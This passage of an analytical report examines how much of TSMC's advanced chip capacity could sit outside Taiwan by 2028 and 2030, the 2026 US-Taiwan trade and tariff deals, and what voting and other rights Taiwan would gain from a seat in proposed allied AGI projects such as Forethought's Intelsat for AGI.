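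On the July call an analyst asked Wei about reports that American companies were talking to TSMC's rivals. Wei replied that changing foundries takes about five years, because customers have to learn a process, test chips on it and then wait for capacity. Wei has an obvious interest in saying so. A customer in an emergency may be able to switch faster, but it would still have to go through those steps.

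Intel may help sooner with packaging. Asked about EMIB-T, a version of Intel's packaging technology, Wei said that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth, and that he welcomed an alternative. Companies rarely welcome a competitor's product, so the remark is good evidence of a shortage. It is weaker evidence that EMIB-T works at scale, because Wei said he knew of it from the newspapers.

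Samsung already makes 2 nm chips in South Korea and has large memory profits to spend on its foundry business. Its plant in Taylor, Texas, has Tesla as a customer under a $16.5 billion contract, signed in July 2025, for chips through 2033. Samsung remains a distant second to TSMC in foundry revenue. Its Korean plants would survive the loss of Taiwan, but they face dangers from North Korea and from any wider war in the region.

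Rapidus, a Japanese company with heavy state backing, is the least proven. It plans to start mass-producing 2 nm chips in Hokkaido in 2027, so it had no commercial output in 2026. Even if it meets that date, it will be getting its first process working with its first customers while TSMC is opening a 3 nm plant in Kumamoto.

Elon Musk's Terafab, a planned chip plant for Tesla and SpaceX in Texas, is at an even earlier stage. Musk wants a test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, but acknowledges that these dates are quite uncertain. Observer reports that TSMC has held talks with Terafab, but that Wei insists TSMC would have to operate any joint factory, while Musk wants Terafab to run its own.

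For now, TSMC's rivals offer an allied project reserve capacity, but there is little proof that it can make accelerators. According to NOWnews, Wei claimed in October that every AI customer works with TSMC.

### How much could be outside Taiwan by 2028 and 2030?

TSMC has published opening dates for some fabs but no capacity total for any future year, so any projection requires assumptions. The projection below covers monthly capacity at the end of each year for processes at 3 nm and newer, because AI chips are likely to use those processes through 2030.

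TSMC's revenue was $46.72 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and 3 nm contributed 33% of its wafer revenue and 2 nm 8%. If wafers bring in 85% of all revenue and sell for $22,000 each at 3 nm and $30,000 at 2 nm, TSMC shipped about 200,000 wafers a month at 3 nm and 35,000 at 2 nm. Together, these were about 16% of the 4.476 million wafers that Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* reports for the quarter. Because 2 nm is still growing, 250,000 wafers a month for the two combined is a reasonable estimate for the end of 2026, all of them made in Taiwan.

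Both cases assume that Taiwan adds capacity for 75,000 wafers a month each year, or three fabs of 25,000, which would bring it to 400,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028 and 550,000 at the end of 2030. They also assume that each fab abroad reaches 25,000 a month. TSMC is building 13 wafer and packaging plants in Taiwan, against five or six overseas. It expects 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027 and is converting 5 nm lines to 3 nm.

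The cases differ in how fast the fabs abroad open and ramp up. On the April earnings call, Wei said that building a fab takes two to three years and ramping it up takes another two to three, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*.

- Fast case. Arizona's second fab opens in the third quarter of 2027, the third Arizona fab and the second Kumamoto fab in mid-2028, and Arizona's fourth and fifth in mid-2029. Each takes two years to reach full output.
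- Slow case. Arizona's second fab opens on time, every later one opens a year late, and each takes three years to reach full output.

In the fast case, Arizona's second fab reaches about 17,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028 and the two newer fabs reach about 6,000 each, for a total of about 30,000. The share is 30,000 ÷ (400,000 + 30,000) ≈ 7%. The slow case includes only Arizona's second fab, at about 11,500 wafers a month.

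The table adds other companies' plants outside Taiwan to TSMC's factories abroad. Epoch AI put their share at 5% to 15% of world capacity at 5 nm and below, and the table uses 15% in the fast case and 5% in the slow one.

| End of year | TSMC wafers per month abroad | TSMC's share abroad | World share outside Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028, slow | 11,500 | 3% | 8% |
| 2028, fast | 30,000 | 7% | 21% |
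| 2030, slow | 58,000 | 10% | 14% |
| 2030, fast | 112,000 | 17% | 29% |

Taiwan would therefore have at least 70% of the world's capacity in 2030, even in the fast case. The weakest assumption is the size of each fab. If every overseas fab reached 35,000 wafers a month, TSMC's overseas share in the fast case would rise from 17% to 22% in 2030.

Plant Services reports that about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and beyond will be in Arizona once the newly announced plants are finished. If half of Taiwan's capacity is at 2 nm or newer in 2030, the fast case puts Arizona's share at about 19% that year, so the plants would be finished some years later. The Trump administration wants American plants to meet 40% of US demand for advanced chips much sooner, by the end of Trump's term in January 2029, according to the Stimson Center. If American customers bought only half of the world's output of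 these chips, meeting that target would take a fifth of world output. The fast case reaches 21% at the end of 2028, but only if Japan and South Korea are counted.

A small share of the world's wafers could still be enough for one project. Making 100,000 Rubin accelerators would take roughly 16,500 wafers at 3 nm, as estimated in the previous section. In the slow case for 2028, Arizona's second fab would make that many in about six weeks. The project would probably run short of packaging before dies, so when a large packaging plant opens outside Taiwan matters more to it than any share in the table.

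### What the hedge covers

TSMC's fabs abroad are most useful for covering ordinary delays. If an earthquake stopped a Taiwanese plant for a few weeks, TSMC could move some 4 nm work to Arizona, and from late 2027 some 3 nm work, without new designs because the fabs run the same processes. But TSMC's lines are full, so even this would delay another customer's order.

TSMC's factories abroad also help it with tariffs. The Straits Times reported in September that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had promised semiconductor tariffs on companies that do not make chips in the United States. TSMC's Arizona plants put it outside that group, and the January 2026 trade deal ties tariff treatment to investment of this kind. The cost is modest. Overseas fabs will lower TSMC's gross margin by almost two percentage points in 2026, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展*, or about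 $3.5 billion on expected revenue of roughly $176 billion. TSMC expects the effect to grow to three or four points as more fabs open.

In a blockade of a month or two, TSMC's Arizona fab would help less than its size suggests. It would keep making accelerator dies, but they could not be packaged, so finished chips already in warehouses outside Taiwan would matter more. The dies would accumulate and become useful once packaging restarted. An allied project could cheaply improve its position by paying for stocks of finished accelerators in member countries.

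TSMC's fabs abroad could not make up for a long loss of the island. Growth in AI computing would collapse for at least the two to three years it takes to build a new fab, and probably longer, because everyone would be ordering the same machines at once. The members would keep some production at 4 nm and 3 nm but lose most of the world's leading-edge capacity and the teams working on the next processes. An adversary with its own chip industry, even a less advanced one, could then catch up. Some people in Taiwan also fear that fabs abroad make this loss more likely by weakening the reasons to defend the island.

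Building backup capacity abroad faster requires the cooperation of Taiwan's government as well as TSMC's money. The government has little power to withhold chips made in Arizona, because they come under American jurisdiction. But under the N-2 rule, it decides when TSMC may move each new process abroad. An allied project could not change that decision through a contract with TSMC, so if it wanted 2 nm production in Arizona or Kumamoto sooner, it would have to offer Taiwan's government something in return.

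## Securing chips through trade and investment deals, without a seat

The United States has so far given Taiwan tariff relief in return for cooperation on chips. In early 2026 AIT and TECRO signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU) on investment on 15 January and an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade on 12 February. Taiwan promised factories, purchases and tighter export controls, but got no say in how anyone uses its chips. If this arrangement secures the supply, an allied AI project has much less reason to offer Taiwan a seat.

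### From a 20% tariff to a signed deal

In April 2025 President Trump declared a national emergency over the US trade deficit and used it to impose "reciprocal" tariffs, extra duties that varied by country. Taiwan's rate came to 20%, on top of the ordinary duty on each product. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that Japan, South Korea and the European Union paid 15% with the ordinary duty included, which put Taiwan's makers of industrial and farm goods at a disadvantage. The reciprocal tariffs mostly spared chips. But the Commerce Department was investigating chip imports under Section 232, the US law that allows tariffs on national-security grounds, and sent the president its findings in December 2025. Taiwan was therefore negotiating over both the tariff its smaller industries already paid and a possible tariff on chips, its largest industry.

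Washington seemed to care less about the trade deficit than about how quickly Taiwanese companies could build chip plants in the United States, according to the consultancy BowerGroupAsia's client note *Taiwan Secures Favorable US Tariff Terms as Semiconductor Investments Expand*. Commerce Secretary Lutnick spoke of shifting 40% of semiconductor capacity during Trump's term. The Stimson Center describes the target as 40% of US demand for advanced chips, a much smaller amount. Taiwan's economy ministry doesn't expect either target to be met by 2029. For processes below 5 nm, it projects a Taiwan-US split of 85% to 15% in 2030 and 80% to 20% in 2036. If American customers buy about half of the world's advanced chips, the 2036 split would cover roughly 40% of US demand, which would meet the Stimson Center's version of the target seven years late.

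The US Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* lists the main terms of the January MOU:

- Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in US production of chips, energy and AI technology.
- Taiwan will provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees, which are promises to repay lenders if a Taiwanese company investing in the United States defaults.
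- The reciprocal tariff on Taiwanese goods will total no more than 15%.
- If the United States puts Section 232 tariffs on chips, Taiwanese companies that build US plants will be able to import a quota of chips duty-free.

Thompson Hine, a US law firm, noted in January that the two sides had not released the text, which matters because they describe the guarantees differently. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, Taiwan's chief negotiator, presented the $250 billion as a ceiling, while the Commerce Department presents it as a minimum. On either account, Taiwan's government pays only if borrowers default.

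The $250 billion in "new" investment probably includes money that TSMC had promised before the deal. BowerGroupAsia attributes about two-thirds of the total, or roughly $167 billion, to TSMC, which had already pledged $165 billion for Arizona by March 2025. Since July 2026, TSMC's pledges alone have exceeded $250 billion.

The February agreement covers ordinary trade and security. According to the Office of the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, Taiwan will remove or reduce 99% of its tariff barriers and plans to buy about $85 billion of American energy, aircraft and equipment between 2025 and 2029. The United States will charge Taiwanese goods 15% or the ordinary duty, whichever is higher. The agreement takes effect only after both sides complete their domestic procedures, including legislative review in Taiwan.

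### Working the quota

A Taiwanese company building a US fab that will make 30,000 wafers a month, for example, may import 2.5 times that amount, or 75,000 wafers' worth of chips a month, free of Section 232 duty during the approved construction period. After the fab is completed, the duty-free allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity, or 45,000 wafers' worth a month.

Once the fab runs at full output, the company can add the fab's 30,000 wafers a month to the 45,000 it imports. It can still supply its American customers with 75,000 wafers a month without paying the duty, as it could during construction, but 40% of them are now made in the US. That matches Lutnick's target, and the quota may have been one way to reach it. The published terms don't explain the multipliers, so the match could be a coincidence.

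The company would be worse off while the new fab is still increasing its output, which can take two to three years. How much worse depends on whether the later quota is based on capacity or actual output, which the two sides have not settled in public. The Commerce Department ties the quota to a company's new US production capacity, but Baker McKenzie, another law firm, describes it as 1.5 times US output. The table shows the difference for a fab running at a third of its capacity.

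| Stage of the 30,000-wafer fab | Made in the US | Duty-free imports | Total free of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under construction | 0 | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| One-third of full output, quota tied to capacity | 10,000 | 45,000 | 55,000 |
| One-third of full output, quota tied to output | 10,000 | 15,000 | 25,000 |
| Full output | 30,000 | 45,000 | 75,000 |

Either way, a company can avoid the dip by starting another fab before the last one opens, as TSMC has done. Its second Arizona fab, at about 25,000 wafers a month, would give it a quota of 62,500 during construction. If the third fab is the same size, the two together would cover 125,000 wafers a month, about half of what TSMC probably makes at 3 nm and 2 nm.

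On imports above the quota, the Commerce Department promises only a "lower preferential" rate. Taiwan's cabinet puts that rate at no more than 15%, including the ordinary duty, and lower if the United States charges everyone less, according to *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款* (聯合新聞網, a Taiwanese news site). If the company with the finished fab imported 60,000 wafers a month, it would pay duty on 15,000 of them. At $22,000 a wafer and a 15% rate, it would owe about $50 million a month. A competitor with no quota, paying a 25% tariff on all 60,000, would owe $330 million a month.

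This arithmetic treats the quota as a number of wafers, but few chips enter the United States as wafers. Most go first to assemblers, often in Asia, and arrive inside servers and phones. Taiwanese chip companies told the same news site that their customers usually calculate the tariff on the finished product. The published terms don't specify whether TSMC's quota would cover a chip inside a server that Foxconn imports. Taiwan's government expects to help each company negotiate its own quota and list of covered products, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan seeks reassurances as U.S. weighs potential semiconductor tariffs* (2026).

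The tariff quota would make little difference to an allied AI project. The 6,700 wafers needed for 100,000 Nvidia B200 accelerators are about 9% of one month's allowance in the example. A data centre in Japan or the Netherlands would pay no US tariff unless its servers passed through the United States. The quota makes it cheaper to import Taiwanese chips into the United States, but it does not give any buyer a right to receive them.

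### What still stands in late 2026

The February agreement defines Taiwan's rate, including its 15% ceiling, by reference to the executive order that created the reciprocal tariffs. TechNews' *美 301 關稅 24 日上路* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court struck down those tariffs later that month and that the administration turned to other powers, including the Trade Act of 1974. The ceiling therefore applied to a tariff that no longer existed.

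The replacement tariffs rest on Section 301 of the 1974 act, which lets the president respond to unfair trade practices after an investigation. In July the United States put a 10% tariff on some Taiwanese goods after an investigation into forced labour. Cheng warned then that the rate was not final, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026). On 25 November the Office of the US Trade Representative proposed 15% for Taiwan, after a separate investigation into excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies. This rate would include the ordinary duty and the forced-labour tariff. Cheng said the 15% rate would affect just over 20% of Taiwan's exports to the United States, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán confía en mantener aranceles pactados con EE.UU* (2026). Chips and servers are exempt. The deadline for a final decision is 11 March 2027, according to Mint's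 *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't*.

For now, Taiwan's traditional exporters pay less than the ceiling their government negotiated. The deal could still help them next year, although that would depend on a stated US intention, not a legal limit. The proposed maximum rates run from 20% to 40%, and the Trade Representative's office intends to cap them at the levels in its trade deals, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US*.

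Chip tariffs are separate, and the United States has barely begun to impose them. On 14 January, the day before AIT and TECRO signed the MOU, Trump ordered a 25% Section 232 tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200. The order, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), exempts chips for US data centres, research, start-ups, consumer electronics and several other uses. According to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026), importers paid little or no tariff on about $143 billion of computer processing units that entered the country in the first half of the year.

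The data-centre exemption may not last. The Commerce Department was due to give the president a review of it by 1 July but had not published one by late August, according to Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*. Stan also reports that the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group with an interest in keeping the exemption, estimates that ending it would cost the United States $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs.

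The chip tariff Lutnick promised in September would be broad, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. The administration had still not announced it by 26 November, so Taiwan's preferential treatment on chips is a promise about a tariff that doesn't exist yet.

Some evidence suggests that Washington would keep the promise. According to the Taipei Times, it capped Section 232 tariffs on Taiwanese car parts and wood products at 15% in May, as the MOU required, although the notice did not mention semiconductors. *Taiwan sees limited chip impact from new US polysilicon tariff* (Chuang, 2026) reports that a 15% tariff on polysilicon, the raw material for silicon wafers, takes effect on 4 December, with exemptions for chip companies that invest in the United States.

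South Korea also has a 15% tariff deal and is a treaty ally of the United States. In November, the Trade Representative's office still warned that South Korea's rate could rise to 25% unless talks eased American concerns about an oversupply of chips, according to The Korea Times' *President defends state backing for chip industry against US tariff scheme* (2026). The complaint concerned tax breaks and state-funded power and water for four new fabs that Samsung and SK Hynix plan at home. Washington could make a similar complaint about Taiwan, where TSMC is building far more capacity than abroad.

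### What the deal leaves out

If a project relied on this deal instead of making Taiwan a member, the deal would need to work in a shortage, and it has no provision for one. AIT and TECRO's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade Between the United States of America and Taiwan* commits Taiwan to buy from American sellers, but its security and commercial provisions do not require Taiwan to sell chips to American buyers, let alone to serve them before others. The published terms of the MOU do not require this either.

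The agreement does more to keep chips from rivals. Taiwan must align its export controls with American ones and adopt new rules to stop advanced chips from reaching "covered nations", a term in US law for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Eight months after signing, Taiwan was still working on this. Economy Minister Kung Ming-hsin said in October, without giving a date, that the government would add AI servers and advanced chips to its control list, which would make unauthorised shipments to China a crime, according to Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs*. The duty also covers only those four countries, so TSMC could still supply a competing AI project elsewhere, such as in the Gulf, unless American export rules prevented it.

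TSMC is not a party to the agreement, which obliges TECRO to "facilitate" and "collaborate" on investment. BowerGroupAsia stresses that companies decide whether and where to build. Washington's power over TSMC comes from the tariff threat and from American law, which applies to TSMC's Arizona plants and many of its exports, and neither depends on the deal.

The February agreement is also easy to end, since either side can terminate it with six months' notice. The United States may impose extra tariffs at any time to protect its economic or national security, and it may end the agreement and reimpose the reciprocal tariff if Taiwan signs a free-trade or digital-trade agreement with China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Tracking Trump's Trade Deals* notes that Trump's reciprocal trade deals give Congress no role and leave room for constant modification. A president who took office in January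 2029 could end the Taiwan agreement by that summer, before most of TSMC's planned American fabs had reached full output.

### What contracts and US law could add

Ordinary contracts fill some of these gaps. A project would usually buy accelerators from a designer such as Nvidia, which has its own contract with TSMC, so its priority would depend on both companies honouring their promises. It could deal more directly with TSMC by designing its own chip or reserving capacity itself. Paying in advance gives the foundry money for machines and a reason to put the buyer ahead of customers who have not.

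Commercial contracts can outlast the governments in office when they are signed. 聯合新聞網 reported that GlobalWafers, a Taiwanese maker of blank silicon wafers with a plant in Texas, has signed the most valuable contract in its history, a ten-year deal to supply the American memory maker Micron. Tesla's contract with Samsung's Texas plant runs until 2033. A project that wanted chips through 2035 could sign similar contracts, though it would have to commit to large orders long before knowing which chips it needed.

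Supply contracts are weakest in a disaster, because they commonly excuse the seller for war, earthquakes and government orders. If Taipei refused an export licence, the buyer might get its deposit back but not its chips. After a war, the buyer would have only a claim for its deposit against a company whose main factories might no longer exist. Exclusivity is also difficult to buy. A customer can stop a foundry from selling the customer's own design to others, but paying TSMC to turn away a rival's designs would mean replacing a large part of TSMC's revenue.

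Inside the United States, the government has a stronger tool in the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and fill them ahead of other orders. Companies are not liable for delaying other customers' orders as a result. The law's definition of national defence includes some military and infrastructure aid to foreign countries, so the president could probably use the act for an allied project as well as an American one. The project's other members would have no right to insist that the president do so.

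If the president used the act to put the project ahead of every other customer at TSMC's first Arizona fab, making the dies for 100,000 B200s would take about ten days. But an American order does not bind the packaging plants in Taiwan, so the act will become more useful when large packaging plants open in Arizona. Congress also has to renew the act's main powers from time to time.

| Instrument | Priority in a shortage | Bars sales to rivals | Binds TSMC | Survives a new president |
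|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOU and trade agreement | No | Only to China and three other countries, through Taiwan's export controls | No | Only if both sides keep it |
| Contract with prepayment | Yes, except in a war or similar disaster | Only for the customer's own designs | Yes, if TSMC signs it | Yes |
| Defense Production Act | Yes, at US plants | No | At US plants only | Yes, if Congress renews it |

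A project that combined all three with a stock of finished accelerators would be reasonably safe in an ordinary shortage. But it could do little about a blockade, and nothing in the table would give it influence over Taiwan's N-2 rule.

### Two readings of the bargain

Supporters of the deal can point to results on both sides. TSMC has raised its American investment to $265 billion, and the Commerce Department official who oversees the tariff agreement called the partnership with Taiwan "phenomenal" in September, according to The Straits Times. Taiwan's government expects the economy to grow by more than 12% in 2026, and exports in the first ten months were up 47.7% on a year earlier, according to 聯合新聞網's *美232半導體關稅* (2026). BowerGroupAsia considers the price modest because Taiwan put relatively little public money at risk. On this reading, the deal gave Washington factories and chips and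 gave Taipei predictable tariffs, without provoking Beijing by giving Taiwan a vote.

The growth in trade is weaker evidence for the deal than it looks, because trade would probably have grown without the MOU. American companies wanted the chips, and the administration exempted them from tariffs. Chips kept flowing in 2026 even while the courts were removing the tariffs the deal was meant to limit and the chip quotas remained unwritten. This still supports the case for supply without a seat, since ordinary demand was enough that year, but it doesn't show whether supply would hold up in a serious disruption.

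Critics consider the bargain one-sided. Taiwan's opposition parties have asked whether the government traded investment for tariff relief and promised too much. Tien Wu of the chip-packaging company ASE said of expanding abroad, "I don't think we have a choice not to do that." The February agreement partly supports this complaint. Its section on economic and national security mostly lists things Taiwan "shall" do, while the United States "intends" to notify Taiwan of trade restrictions and "may" take Taiwan's cooperation into account. Taiwan also resolves to spend more than 3% of GDP on defence.

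The concessions did not bring Taiwan reliable help with security either. The United States promised to "streamline and enhance" defence trade, but in October a $14 billion arms package was still waiting for Trump's approval, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's envoy prods Trump administration on stalled arms sale*. Trump has called such sales a "very good negotiating chip" with Beijing. He had approved a record $11 billion package the previous December, so the delay may be temporary.

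The critics' case against the tariffs has little bearing on whether Taiwan should have a seat in an AI project. Japan and South Korea have defence treaties with the United States, yet they face the same 15% tariff, and Washington has warned South Korea that its rate could rise. A vote on how to train and use AI models would not have changed the tariffs or prevented the warning.

Their case is stronger on export controls. In 2026 Taiwan agreed to follow American rules on who may buy advanced chips, including future changes to them, without getting a formal part in writing them. An allied project would probably add more rules on where chips may go and who may use them, and Taiwan's officials would have to enforce them against Taiwanese companies. It is much less certain that Taiwan would enforce stricter rules as willingly for a project it had not joined.

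## Working out what a seat would add

Whether a seat would give Taiwan real influence over export rules and other decisions depends on the rights that come with it, and these vary widely between plans for an allied project. Forethought's plan describes those rights in the most detail and deals most directly with Taiwan.

### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought calls its proposed project "Intelsat for AGI". The original Intelsat was a treaty organisation, based in Washington, that built the first global network of communications satellites. Member countries invested in it, earned a return and voted roughly in proportion to their stakes. An earlier Forethought paper, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, suggested Intelsat as one model for AI but left membership and voting shares to later work. The January 2026 plan tentatively proposes both, though Forethought says in a footnote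 that it has growing doubts about whether an international project is desirable at all.

The project would hire one or more AI companies to develop AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. Members would stop training frontier models outside it. If this worked, the members would own a near-monopoly on AGI, and Taiwan would lose far more by staying out than it does by not signing Pax Silica's declaration.

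The nine founders would be the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence, and four countries that matter to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan matters to that supply chain at least as much as any of those four, but because the plan is meant to attract China, Taiwan could join only later, as "Chinese Taipei". It would then buy equity like any other later member, perhaps at a reduced price in return for providing chip fabs. The model is uncomfortable for Taipei, since the original Intelsat removed Taiwan from membership.

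### Rights that only founders have

Founders would get four things that later members would not:

- A place in the founders' approval. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what goals to train into it, would need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders as well as two-thirds of the votes.
- Data centres on their soil. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries.
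- Access to kill switches that could shut the data centres down.
- A part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nobody could unlock the weights unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

The data centres, switches and encrypted weights are safeguards in case the United States breaks the agreement. A government that had developed AGI on its own territory might be tempted to seize the project, and losing a vote wouldn't stop it. Founders could still cut the power or refuse to unlock the model. Forethought concedes that Washington might not accept kill switches controlled by other countries, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy those.

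Later members would share the profits in proportion to their investment, vote according to their equity and have the right to buy frontier chips. The right to buy chips is less obviously useful to Taiwan, which makes them, though Taiwanese data centres do need Nvidia's finished products.

Countries that never joined could still be "in good standing" if they had not attacked a member or trained a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP (a count of arithmetic operations) without the project's permission. They would get access to some models, a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty, and a part of the 10% of equity that the plan sets aside for them. Half of that 10% goes to countries in equal shares and half by population. With about 195 countries and 8.2 billion people, Taiwan's part would be:

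5% ÷ 195 + 5% × (23.3 million ÷ 8.2 billion) ≈ 0.026% + 0.014% = 0.04%

An average founder other than the United States would have nearly fifty times as much. The promise about sovereignty would also be worth less to Taiwan than to other outsiders, because none of the nine founders recognises it as a state and Beijing would argue that sovereignty over Taiwan belongs to China.

### Working the votes

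The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%, or a little under 2% each on average. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be sold in stages to later members, companies and individuals. Votes would be proportional to equity, but only countries could vote.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone, whatever stake Taiwan bought. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders' combined 67% would be just enough without any later member, but only if all nine agreed. If one of the eight smaller founders objected, the rest would have 65.1% on average and would need another 1.5 points from later members.

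Suppose that Taiwan held 5%. That is more than two and a half times the average stake among the other founders, and easily enough for a place on the board of governors, which admits every country with more than 1% of the investment. The effect on major decisions depends on where the shares come from and whether Taiwan is a founder:

- Taiwan is a later member and buys its 5% from the 23% on sale. The United States and Taiwan together have 57% and need another 9.7 points. If all the other founders were in favour, they would supply 15. Two average founders could now object without stopping a decision, so Taiwan's votes would make it easier for Washington to get its way.
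- Taiwan is a tenth founder and its 5% comes out of the other founders' 15%. The ten still hold 67%. If Taiwan objected, the rest would have 62% and would need almost 5 points from later members.
- Taiwan is a tenth founder and its 5% comes out of the 23% on sale. The ten hold 72%, and the original nine could still outvote Taiwan with their 67%.

Taking the 5% from the United States would cut its holding to 47% and end its majority, so Washington would almost certainly refuse.

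These sums assume that every share votes, which is unlikely. Companies and individuals, who get no vote, could buy part of the 23%. Forethought lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so the 10% for countries in good standing probably carries no votes either, at least while non-members hold it. With fewer voting shares, fewer points of equity are needed to reach a voting threshold. In the table, Taiwan has bought 5 points as a later member.

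| Shares without votes | Points needed for two-thirds | Points the US needs beyond its 52 | The same, if Taiwan votes with the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 14.7 | 9.7 |
| The 10 set aside | 60 | 8 | 3 |
| The 10 set aside and 12 held by companies | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| The 10 set aside and 18 held by companies | 48 | 0 | 0 |

Once 22% of the equity carries no vote, the United States has two-thirds of the remaining votes by itself. It would also start out in that position. Before anyone had bought any of the 23%, and with the 10% not voting, the United States would hold 52 of 67 voting points, or 78%. (If the bar were two-thirds of all equity, shares without votes would work like objections and the founders would need near-unanimity. But the draft treaty refers to two-thirds of "vote share", so this seems the less likely meaning.)

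The founders' approval would then be the only check on the United States that involves voting. With nine founders, two-thirds is six, so Washington would need the approval of five of the other eight. With ten, two-thirds rounds up to seven, so it would need six of the other nine. In either case, four founders could block a major decision.

Adding Taiwan would therefore never make it easier to get the founders' approval, and would make it harder only when Taiwan disagreed with Washington. Washington would still need five of the other eight if Taiwan voted with it, and would need six if Taiwan objected. Taiwan's vote would be decisive whenever the United States and exactly five of the eight were in favour. If the eight voted at random, this would happen in 56 of 256 cases (22%). Real votes are not random, but a later member in the bottom two rows of the table would never cast a deciding vote.

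This makes a discrepancy in Forethought's plan important. The summary requires two-thirds of the founders to approve major decisions, but the draft treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the vote share. The difference is probably an oversight, because the appendix is supposed to spell out the same proposal. But under the treaty as drafted, the United States could probably take every major decision alone once enough shares had gone to companies. A founder's vote would then be worth no more than a later member's, and only the data centres, kill switches and encrypted weights would set founders apart.

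The draft's admission rules are more favorable to Taiwan. Excluding an applicant that is willing to invest and follow the rules counts as a major decision, so it needs two-thirds of the votes. The United States could block an exclusion if it held more than a third of the votes. In that case, if China joined first, it would need American votes to keep "Chinese Taipei" out. Taiwan would also need American votes to keep China out, even if it were a founder.

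### Where other plans put Taiwan

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading Western AI companies. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, lists Taiwan among the allies, alongside Japan and South Korea, and TSMC among the companies. But membership would give any ally little power. Belfield thinks the partners probably wouldn't vote. The US government would probably notify and consult the others and then decide, and an ally that disagreed could complain or leave.

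Belfield's model for this is the programme that developed the F-35 fighter jet. The United States led it, and its partners joined in three tiers. A partner's tier reflected how much it paid, and affected how much technology it received, which subcontracts it could bid for and when it got its aircraft. A similar arrangement could give Taiwan early access to the project's models and a share of the work without deciding whether it may vote alongside recognised states. The computing clusters would be in the United States under American security, so no ally would host a data centre that it could shut down.

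Part of Belfield's plan would work without Taiwan as a member. The project would commit to buying the next generation of AI chips before they were made, and TSMC and Nvidia could accept that commitment as ordinary companies.

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a partnership, without the United States or China, of "bridge powers", countries with AI talent, data and computing power but too little of them to stay at the frontier alone. The main text and notes do not mention Taiwan. In the notes, Abecassis and colleagues write that access to computing power means, in practice, "U.S.-produced GPUs", and acknowledge that their plan assumes continued access to chips that American companies sell. The plan relies on five European "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each, and each would need about as much from Taiwan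 as the 100,000-accelerator cluster estimated earlier.

Taiwan would have reason to hesitate about joining, though it might seem a natural bridge power. Abecassis and colleagues want the partnership's members to depend less on American AI, while Taiwan depends on the United States for arms and possibly for its defence. It could supply the partnership without joining an effort to reduce reliance on American AI.

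A different kind of agreement would give Taiwan a much larger role. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until they can develop it safely. It expects the United States and China to be the main parties, and names Taiwan and the Netherlands as other key players because of their place in the chip supply chain. Its proposed text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)*, would allow only parties to own or operate chip factories that might contribute to superintelligence without supervision.

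Under a literal reading of that rule, TSMC's most advanced fabs could not keep running unless Taiwan were a party or another party's signature covered it. Beijing would say that China's signature covers Taiwan. Accepting that claim would make the PRC responsible for inspecting TSMC, which Taipei could hardly agree to. Otherwise, Taiwan would need a way to sign alongside China. Of these plans, the halt agreement therefore gives the strongest reason to make Taiwan a party, but it would also be among the hardest for Taiwan to join.

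*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) avoids much of the problem by using a company instead of a treaty. Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would let private investors, funds and governments around the world buy shares in one or more AGI companies, probably American. Any one country might be limited to 20%. The main text does not mention Taiwan, but nothing in the model would require the other shareholders to take a position on its status. Taiwan's government could buy shares through a fund, or TSMC could hold them.

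A stake of this kind might carry few votes. In Bostrom's illustration, a class A share has one vote and a class C share has 1,000, but both earn the same profit per share. In a company with a million class A shares and 1,000 class C shares, the class C holders would have half the votes and about 0.1% of the profits. An owner of 5% of the class A shares would have 2.5% of the votes. Bostrom suggests that only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI might be able to buy the shares with more votes, and that key parties might receive class C as founder shares. Taiwan would therefore still have to bargain for influence, but it would be bargaining over the terms of a share issue.

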